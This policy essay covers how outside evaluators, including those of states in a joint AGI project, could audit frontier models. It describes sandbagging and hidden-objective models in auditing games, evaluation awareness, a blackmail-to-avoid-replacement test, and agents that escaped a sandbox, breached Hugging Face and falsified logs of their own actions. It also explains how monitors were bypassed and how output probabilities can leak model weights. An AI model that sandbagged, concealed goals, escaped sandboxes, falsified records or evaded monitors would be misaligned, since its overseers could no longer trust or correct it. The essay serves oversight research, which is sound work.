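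According to thezvi, the system card for Opus 4.6 reports, with some qualification, that steering did little to reduce unexpressed awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues re-analysed transcripts from the same audit with their own tool and found that steering did reduce awareness in the three evaluations where the tool had detected an appreciable amount. Researchers at the same company, working on the same model, thus got different impressions of whether steering had worked, depending on the measure they used.

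### Does the access help auditors find a planted flaw?

To test an auditing method properly, researchers need to know what it should find, so they train a flaw into a model and ask other people to look for it. In one such test, which Anthropic ran in 2025, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

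The objective was to exploit biases in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on fabricated documents about a supposed Oxford paper that listed 52 of these biases. It then taught the model to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. For example, the model would add chocolate to recipes and avoid telling users to see a doctor.

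The successful teams had both white-box access and the training data, which the fourth team lacked, and the data may have mattered more. The result is therefore weaker evidence for white-box access than it looks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in earlier work on this task depended crucially on the data. AI agents acting as auditors had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, including the fabricated documents, and failed with one trained on text without them. The autoencoder may therefore have worked as a complicated way of searching the data.

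Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents different combinations of tools to separate the two advantages. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, decoded the activations, and read that this was a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any combination. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and reading activations gave them no further advantage. Agents with the data from every stage did worse, because they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected to find the cause.

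This is good evidence that internals can reveal a hidden objective without the training data. But the researchers had help that a state's scientists would lack. They read activations from just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had already located the relevant concept. Output from tools trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through included specific biases but not the idea that connected them. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from internals, though they checked the new grader against their own judgement of 22 reports. They told the agents to find the cause of the model's misalignment, so the agents already knew that something was wrong. The experiment included no sound models, so it could not measure false alarms.

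AISI's game did include sound models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models and a blue team of three or four people tried to work out which were underperforming on purpose. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were doing so. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on a wide range of tasks unless its input contained a secret password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools had its usual four-space indentation. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them strange habits, such as overusing double negatives, and padded out a small model to look larger than it was.

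| | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Methods | Reading transcripts, prompting, deception probes | Also fine-tuning |
| Underperforming models caught | Oak | Cedar |
| Honest models wrongly suspected | Three of three | Two of three |
| Correct verdicts | One of five | Two of five |

The blue team had the weights throughout, but it was not allowed to train the models in the first phase. It relied mainly on transcripts and prompting, and became confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. A deception probe had correctly pointed to one of the underperforming models on many tasks, but it had also reacted to the double negatives, and the team did not trust it enough to act on it. Taylor and colleagues think relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better verdicts. Access to internals therefore helped less than it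 might have, because the team could not tell when to trust the probe results.

Fine-tuning worked best. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. The blue team caught Cedar this way, but did not have time to train Oak on a hacking challenge and wrongly became less suspicious of it. Fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove deception. For many purposes this would not matter. For example, a government that wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon needs to measure its full performance, whatever the reason for the earlier failure.

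The red team directly trained models to underperform. Taylor and colleagues say this resembles a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, and that such models may be harder to detect than ones that learn to underperform by accident. An outer-tier state that distrusted the core would have much the same worry. But the passwords may have made these models easier to fix by fine-tuning than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goal. The study had only one blue team and ten models across the trial and final games, so it could not estimate how often any method works.

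### Why the readings are hard to trust

Researchers cannot directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so they have to validate their tools indirectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared evaluations with real use, steered the model towards and away from awareness, and rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. Their tool's readings generally moved in the expected direction. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those evaluations the model never mentioned a test. But the researchers do not consider the numbers calibrated, so a reading of 20% does not mean that the model believed it was being tested 20% of the time. Two methods can also disagree. Anthropic found that its probe for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview was noisy and only weakly correlated with the decoded text.

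The tools also miss things. In one evaluation, which tests whether a model will blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the natural language autoencoder detected less awareness of being tested than the model had expressed in writing. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, but the tool found no sign of the suspicion even in tokens next to where the model had written it. Since a tool can miss a thought the model has written down, its failure to detect an unwritten thought is weak evidence that the thought is absent.

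The tool's decoded descriptions also make a substantial number of false claims about the text the model was reading, such as naming a historical source that the text never mentions. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have no equivalent check for claims about the model's beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the tool to suggest explanations and confirming them by other means. For instance, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, the decoded text suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then found faulty training data that explained the mistake.

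A tool that works on one model may be useless on the next. Natural language autoencoders start as copies of a particular model and read a particular layer, so each new model needs its own autoencoder. Anthropic's steering results for Mythos Preview came from an early version of the model, not the final one. An outer-tier state with a small team would probably have to rely on the core to rebuild the tools for every release.

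That would leave the core supplying both the model and the tools for evaluating it. The Norwegian research institute Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks or on configurations that its public API does not offer. In the experiment with AI auditors, the target, the auditor and the grader were all Claude models. O'Brien adds that developers used both Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to debug their own evaluation systems, and that a misaligned model could exploit this practice to sabotage the tests.

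A dishonest developer could also train a model to look innocent to a known detector. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which training hid a model's behaviour from white-box detectors, though Apollo Research argues, perhaps correctly, that training suppresses signals in activations less easily than signals in outputs. Taylor and colleagues barred their red team from training against detectors because they wanted to represent a case in which evaluators keep their detectors out of the model's training. A state could do that only by building some of its own detectors and keeping them secret. It could practise building them on open models, for which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released training code and finished tools.

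### Apollo's case for parity

Apollo Research nevertheless thinks evaluators should assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects any black-box result. At a minimum, it wants outside evaluators to have access to raw reasoning, fine-tuning, activations, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If the developer suppresses a model's evaluation awareness in its own tests, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same through interfaces called "steerable endpoints". Apollo has an interest in this access because it would use it, but the o3 experiment supports at least part of its case. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that Apollo's assumption is too broad, since telling their models about an evaluation did not in itself change much. An evaluator still needs a way to find out whether awareness affects the model it is testing.

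Apollo's broader proposal is that outside evaluators should get access functionally equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works as well. This parity rule would suit a treaty better than a fixed list of tools, which could be out of date within a year. It would also let a state's scientists repeat the core's experiments instead of taking the results on trust.

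But parity gives outsiders only the tools that insiders already use. If the core never checked the model for loyalty to the core's own member governments, it might have no relevant tool to share. An outer-tier state would want parity as a minimum, and the right to run probes and steering experiments of its own design. Whether a project could grant all this without exposing the weights depends partly on engineering.

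### What could an outer-tier scientist certify today?

If a state's scientists could fine-tune a model, they could certify that it still failed at a specified dangerous task after training on correct examples. This would be most convincing for tasks with clear right answers, the only kind AISI's game covered.

If the joining states could also steer the model, they could certify how much its behaviour on a given set of tests changed when they suppressed its awareness of being tested. For example, they could usefully report that deception on those tests did not increase under steering. They could not certify that the model no longer suspected it was being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its own limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

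They could not certify that a model has no hidden loyalty. On the illustrative figures above, a clean result would bring the chance of a hidden loyalty below 1% only if the tests caught at least about 92% of flaws. In AISI's game, the blue team caught one of the two underperforming models in each phase, while wrongly suspecting most of the honest ones. Two models are too few to estimate a catch rate, and a hidden loyalty is a different sort of flaw from underperformance, but none of the published games supports a catch rate near 92%.

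Searching the training data might be a better way to find a deliberately planted loyalty than studying the activations, since the agents that searched the right part of the data quickly found the fabricated documents. But a core that had planted the loyalty could leave the incriminating documents out of the data it showed to visiting scientists. The scientists would then need a way to check that the data was complete, and they could not do that by examining the finished model.

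## Is access to finished models enough, or must evaluators work inside the project?

Visiting scientists would have to examine the systems that hold the training data and talk to the people who run those systems to find out whether the core has shown them all of the data. Other safety evidence is also available only inside the developer.

### What a finished model leaves out

Before releasing their models, developers use them internally to write code, run experiments and help train and monitor other models, often with fewer restrictions than customers' versions have. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A right to test models just before release would not have helped, because the harm came earlier.

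OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic goes unmonitored. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that the monitors that read the reasoning of OpenAI's models were not running on the cybersecurity tests from which the models escaped. An outsider who knew only the percentage would have had no reason to ask about those tests. The paper comes from GovAI, a research organisation, and its first author also led the work on the three access levels.

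A model's training history matters too. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version will not be enough to assess scheming, in which a model covertly works towards aims its developers did not intend. It wants outsiders to examine the whole later part of training, including intermediate versions, the rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that a technical error made a model's reward depend partly on what it wrote in its private reasoning in 8% of training episodes. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that earns rewards, whatever it is actually doing. Testers who read the finished model's reasoning would need to know about the error to judge how far to trust it.

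Safety also depends on what people do with warnings. A monitor may flag a dangerous action, but a filter may discard the flag or a reviewer may read it too late. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring.

Evaluators can answer some questions without working inside the project. Whether a released model could help an amateur build a weapon depends mostly on the model and its safeguards, and scientists can investigate both from outside. They can also study unreleased models remotely. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. A developer could also build remote testers a copy of its internal systems. But the developer would have to keep the copy updated, and the testers would have trouble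 checking its accuracy, which a state that distrusted the core could not take for granted.

### What an embedded assessment involves

Embedded evaluators get access comparable to that of employees in similar jobs. They usually work in the developer's offices, as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors do in their industries. Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that evaluators and developers should settle in advance. Their recommendations are for companies, so the table's last column applies them to a scientist seconded by an outer-tier state.

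| Question | What the paper recommends | What it would mean for the seconded scientist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment | The state would also want to know who uses the models, and for what |
| How do they gather information? | Through the same systems, staff and documents as comparable employees, with reasons for any refusal | The core might refuse on grounds of national security and keep its reasons secret |
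| How long do they stay? | Continuously | The state would need a replacement ready before each posting ended |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | The scientist would need a right to stay during an emergency, when the core might want visitors out |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence and legal protections, all agreed beforehand | A treaty would have to settle whose secrecy law binds the scientist |
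| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions | The home government might need a fuller report than the public gets |
| Where do they take serious concerns? | To a senior safety employee, then the board or a similar body, and in the worst cases a government | The treaty would have to say which government |

The paper focuses on risks from AI used inside the developer, but suggests that later assessments could cover other matters, such as whether a company keeps a promise to slow down. An outer-tier state might want them to cover the draft treaty's promise on sovereignty too, since an embedded scientist could at least ask for records of who had used a model. But the core's governments would probably refuse to show records of military or intelligence work, which matter most for checking that promise.

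### What evaluators did in 2026

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. The evaluator found activity that the monitors did not cover and simple ways to get past them. METR described one of the flaws as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is the best evidence so far for placing evaluators inside a developer, since a remote tester would probably have missed that flaw. Anthropic has since fixed some of the vulnerabilities. It received the evaluator's full 26-page report, while only some of METR's own staff received even a redacted version.

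The second case was an investigation of the Hugging Face incident in July and August by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI and stayed for six. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 to run. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the activity of the agents under investigation. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, those agents had falsified the record of their own actions.

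Working on site still helped the investigators. They could ask how OpenAI had put the data together, and they requested a more complete set of transcripts when they saw the limits of the first. After an accident, a state's scientists would want to ask about the data and request more of it. But they would also want to query the model, and six days would be very little time to investigate an incident of that size.

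In its next study, METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October, investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It had approached a similar question from outside in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks through an API over ten business days (METR, 2026). In the longer study, a small team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, along with computing and staffing records, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

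An outer-tier state would badly want to know this number because it affects how long governments have to prepare. No test of a single finished model could produce it. But even after eleven weeks with internal records, METR's estimate still covered a wide range, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

Readers of the study cannot check much of it either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms the important evidence it could not discuss.

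METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the same section of an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion.

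On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like" access. Six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

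These terms are much better than those METR had when it tested finished models earlier in the year. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic could edit METR's summary for Claude Opus 5.5, though METR signed off on the final text. The eleven-week study allowed Anthropic broader redactions than the October terms do, presumably because the work began in August under an earlier agreement.

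### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different job:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.
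- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training by reward), setting its own priorities within the agreed access. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitors.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models' internals during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

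Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot with OpenAI, on which Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The paper calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

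Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter limit. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee could act on a finding, but under the same rule an outer-tier state would learn nothing about the models it had no other way to test.

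Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A state could usefully copy this term, because a list of refusals would show where its assurance was weakest, even if it could not see the evidence.

### Pledges and doubts

The current programmes grew out of promises by the companies' chief executives in September. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could verify its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Sam Altman then made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Companies also signed the less demanding White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators,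 according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Anthropic's stated reason is that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish all the relevant evidence, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see the private evidence and report their conclusions. Outside evaluators could also save the companies money by finding weaknesses before they lead to incidents. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

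OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. It would be harder to justify for evidence that a model was unsafe to release, if the delay kept an outer-tier state from hearing about it until after the release.

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly say that it does not deliver what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks OpenAI may well have met the White House Accord. But he concludes that OpenAI has not met the stronger pledge of employee-level access and appears to be retreating from it. Transluce also says that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

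NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

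The rule about approaches is the most worrying of these restrictions because an employee who wanted to report something managers had hidden would have to tell the company first. A state's scientist under the same rule would lose much of the benefit of working inside the project.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns that evaluators may get into a company's operations without producing useful results. The Hugging Face investigation supports this concern. METR and Redwood were on site, but their records were incomplete, some were false, and the tools they used to read them made mistakes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of METR's new access to Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests also matter. Embedded work is especially hard to repeat. Another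 team can rerun a test on a saved model, but it cannot rerun an interview or observe last month's monitoring system in use. A seconded scientist would therefore need to keep dated records and, where possible, saved copies of what they had tested.

METR said in its summary for Claude Opus 5.5 that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, or to assess whether the model had any particular alignment properties. A government that treated the existence of an outside evaluation as assurance of safety would be claiming more than METR did.

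Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because it has too few staff, close ties to Anthropic, and no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models. Its published disagreements with Anthropic also suggest that these ties have not stopped it from criticising the company publicly. Those disagreements do not resolve the concern about authority, which matters most if a finding would be damaging to the company.

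### If the evaluator answers to a foreign government

A scientist from an outer-tier state might be more independent of the industry than METR's staff, with fewer friends in it and a career that did not depend on it. But the core would have more reason to worry about the scientist's loyalties.

Placing evaluators inside the project would start with vetting. OpenAI has to approve each Transluce employee who works on site and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the core applied the same test, it could treat employment by another government as a conflict. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent for this kind of control, because a state must consent to each inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends, partly to protect industrial secrets. A joint project would probably want the same right. It could then reject the scientists most likely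 to find problems, so a treaty might limit the number of refusals or require the core to accept a substitute from a list drawn up by the rejected scientist's state.

Scientists who pass the vetting might still not get the same access as employees. In US facilities that handle the most sensitive intelligence, cleared staff constantly escort visitors who have no clearance. A scientist under escort could read documents and watch demonstrations, but could hardly have a frank conversation with an engineer who was worried about a model. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Employees might be less open with a scientist who worked for a foreign government, even if the rules allowed it, particularly if they thought the scientist was reporting to an intelligence service.

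The scientist could also become too loyal to the project. After a year of working with its staff, and perhaps hoping for a job there, an evaluator may be reluctant to embarrass them. To protect a developer's secrets, Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join its competitors. An outer-tier state would want a similar delay before its scientists could join the project. US law already imposes a one-year wait before certain senior bank examiners can take paid work with a bank they supervised.

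Conflicts over secrecy law are harder to settle by contract. If the host government classified part of the project, a government scientist from another state might commit a crime in the host country by telling their own ministry about it, or breach their duties at home by keeping quiet. A private evaluator can usually avoid this conflict by signing and following a non-disclosure agreement. For a government scientist, the two governments would have to agree in advance on what the scientist may report and promise not to prosecute reports within those terms.

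They would also have to plan for demands for information from courts and parliaments at home. A US court once made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators facing such a demand should warn the developer where the law allows, and ask the court to keep the material confidential. A core government might not find that enough if a foreign parliament wanted the scientist's notes.

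It remains unclear what the scientist may tell the home government. Existing practice offers little guidance, because the 2026 agreements mostly regulate what evaluators publish, and evaluators often withhold information even from their own colleagues. METR (2026) uses six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information to a small group. Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) acknowledges that disclosure norms vary between developers, government agencies and independent evaluators, and its paper *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes principles for all of them. General principles would still not settle what a scientist inside another government's secret project could report to their own.

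A treaty could set separate rules for publication and confidential reporting. The public might get a redacted report, while a few named officials in the home government would get the conclusions, the main evidence and a list of what the core had withheld. When Anthropic redacts METR's evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement, whereas a government could rely on its own scientist inside the project, whom it had chosen and could question in person.

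The core might object that it wanted to keep its methods from these very officials, since their state could resume training frontier models. It might therefore let the scientist report only a verdict, such as that monitoring was inadequate, without the technical reasons. A verdict from a trusted scientist would still be useful to the home government, but the government would find it much harder to persuade anyone else with it.

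Alternatively, scientists from several outer-tier states could work for a joint inspectorate, as IAEA inspectors work for the agency rather than their home countries. The core would then need to vet only one organisation and negotiate one set of reporting rules. Each state would give up some control over what its scientists investigated and when it heard the results, and would have to trust the inspectorate to pass on findings that some of its members might prefer to withhold.

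## Can deep access be given without giving away the means to build the model?

Core members would have a serious reason to refuse much of this access. Whatever helps a foreign scientist judge a model may also help the scientist's government copy it, attack it or train one of its own. A few years of visits might leave an outer-tier state much better placed to resume training frontier models if it decided to.

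### What could leak

A stolen copy of the weights would give a state the finished model at once. Knowing the architecture (the model's internal layout, such as the number and width of its layers) or the training methods would not give the state a model to run, but it would save a lot of trial and error if the state had the computing power to train one. Knowing how to get around the safeguards is more useful for attacking a model than for building one. A state could also train an imitation on the model's answers, which takes only ordinary queries, though a very large number of them.

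| What could leak | Access that exposes it | Main protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | A copy of the model; possibly activations and gradients in bulk | Keep the weights on the core's servers or in sealed hardware |
| Architecture | Output probabilities, activations, technical documents | Return fewer numbers and limit requests |
| Training methods | Breakdowns of the training data, internal reports, work inside the project | Supervised reading rooms, redaction |
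| Ways round safeguards | Versions without safety training, fine-tuning, details of filters | Temporary accounts, logs, strict storage of findings |
| Know-how in people's heads | Conversations and long stays | Vetting, escorts, waiting periods before new jobs |

Charnock and colleagues rate white-box access as the riskiest kind in their taxonomy, because activations and gradients (which measure how each weight affects the output) make it easier to reverse-engineer a model. They also warn that evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how between them. They think leaks are unlikely and that precautions from other industries can probably contain the risk. But they were considering companies and outside evaluators. A government that wanted to restart frontier training would gain more from a leak than a private evaluator would, and the threat of a lawsuit would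 deter it less.

### How output probabilities revealed part of a model

Numbers that look harmless can reveal part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of commercial models using only the access that paying customers had.

In its last step, a language model multiplies its final internal state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

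scores = *W* · *g*(*p*)

Here *p* is the prompt, *W* is the matrix, and *g*(*p*) is the final internal state, which is a list of *h* numbers. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while *h*, the width of the model, is only a few thousand. Every list of 100,000 scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same *h* columns of *W*.

An attacker can use this to measure *h* by sending many random prompts and recording the list of scores each one returns. The first *h* lists are independent, and each later list is a combination of earlier ones. On an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of independent lists rose with the number of prompts and stopped at 2,048. More matrix algebra on the same lists gives *W*, up to an unknown linear transformation.

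No commercial API that the researchers knew of returned every score. Some returned the probabilities of the top few tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, which was enough to reconstruct the remaining scores. The researchers extracted the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. They found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200, and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

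The last layer is a small part of a model, and nobody could build a competitor from it. The result matters here because output probabilities also help testers deal with rare failures. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests that legal agreements could plausibly manage the risk, and that developers might learn to detect the systematic queries such an attack needs. A core willing to give outsiders these probabilities could probably do so with a cap on requests.

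### Honest evaluators are targets too

The core would also have to worry about thieves breaking into the evaluators' systems. METR (2026) disclosed two such attempts on its own systems. In March, one of its researchers put an app written largely by AI on a public server, where a fault silently disabled the login check. An attacker found the server, prompted an AI agent running there to reveal METR's key for public models, and used the key to steal about $600,000 worth of usage over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its normal work produces huge numbers of requests and many spurious errors.

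In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models, and they used AI agents heavily to search for weaknesses. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed a database that mistakenly included some output from sensitive models. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The hackers had probed the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

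So METR lost nothing that would help a rival state. But it also handles keys to unreleased models and information about architectures and training, and it had invested in security before these incidents. A small country's new testing institute would probably be easier to break into, and foreign intelligence services would have good reason to try. This is an argument for leaving the model and most of the data where they are, so that a breach of the institute would expose less.

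### Leaving the model where it is

Under structured access, the state's scientists send a request to the core's server. The server checks that the request is permitted, carries it out and sends back the result. The weights never leave the server. The permitted operations can include fine-tuning and some work on the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues suggest adding accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each evaluator's job requires, and a log of all evaluator activity.

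How much such an interface leaks depends on what it returns. To use a probe, for example, scientists need the product *h* · *v*, where *h* now stands for an activation and *v* for the direction they are looking for. The server could return only this product, a single number, and withhold the activation. But if the activation contains 10,000 numbers, scientists could solve for all of them using its products with 10,000 independent directions. The core would therefore have to limit how many directions they could try on any one activation.

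The core should find test scores much easier to release than raw internals, because scores carry far less information. As a rough illustration, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up eight trillion bits. A malicious scoring program could hide pieces of the weights in its scores, but a whole-number score between 0 and 100 carries less than seven bits, so getting all the weights out would take more than a trillion scores. If the model has 100 layers of 10,000 numbers at two bytes each, it produces two million bytes of raw activations per token, and half a million tokens would yield as many bytes as the weights. Someone with those activations might not be able to work out the weights, but the core could not rule it out on volume alone.

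Some evidence, such as incident reports and training records, can't be summarized as scores. The core could let visitors read these documents on site in supervised rooms, under escort and without their own devices. This stops visitors from copying the documents, but they still remember what they read.

All these arrangements leave the core in control of the machines, which means that it can see every question the scientists ask.

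### The testers' own secrets

Bucknall and colleagues argue that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do, and that most proposals for secure access have overlooked this. They say the evaluator and the model's owner have a mutual privacy problem when each needs something from the other that the other wants to keep private. For instance, the evaluator needs access to model internals that the owner wants to protect, while the owner wants to check that the evaluator keeps to the agreed limits, and the monitoring would reveal test questions that the evaluator wants to keep private.

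Evaluators have several reasons to hide their questions. If the questions end up in training data, even by accident, later scores will overstate what the model can do in general. Tests on weapons or hacking may contain dangerous or secret information. And a developer who knows the test can prepare for it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that recognised the official emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. An AI developer would not need such software, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. Some developers promise not to record certain customers' requests, but the customers cannot check this.

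One objection is that secrecy makes evaluations worse. Anthropic said it could have helped METR, then called ARC, find more concerning behaviour in a model if it had known more about METR's methods. Bucknall and colleagues answer that developers could instead give evaluators more access and information, and that independence may justify having to rediscover some things the developer already knew. For an outer-tier state, the right choice probably depends on what it is testing for. The core's help might matter more than secrecy in tests for bioweapons skills, but not in a search for hidden loyalties to the core.

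A neutral intermediary could see both sides' secrets and tell each only what it needed to know. Bucknall and colleagues think this could be politically difficult, because developers would have to give up some control. In a joint AGI project, the two sides would also have to find a third party they both trusted with the weights.

### Running a secret test in a sealed machine

A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, could take the place of the intermediary. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops, so even the machine's owner cannot read the contents. The manufacturer also builds a secret into each chip that lets the chip sign reports, and publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

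The signed report, called an attestation, lists hashes of all the software the enclave has loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Ideally, each side can rebuild the software from its published source code and check that the hashes match, so it knows what will happen to its data before sending any.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, turned this into a protocol for testing AI models. Suppose that an outer-tier state has 500 secret questions about making pathogens more dangerous. The test would run roughly as follows:

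1. The state and the core agree on what the test will report and who will receive it. Here, both will learn only how many questions the model answered correctly.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a rented machine. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks for an attestation and checks the hashes against those it expects.
4. If necessary, each side uploads a dummy version of its model or test so that the other can write code that works with it.
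5. The core sends in the encrypted weights and the code that runs the model. The state sends in its encrypted questions and scoring code. Either side may black out parts of its code, and a program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
6. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code. Nothing runs until both approve.
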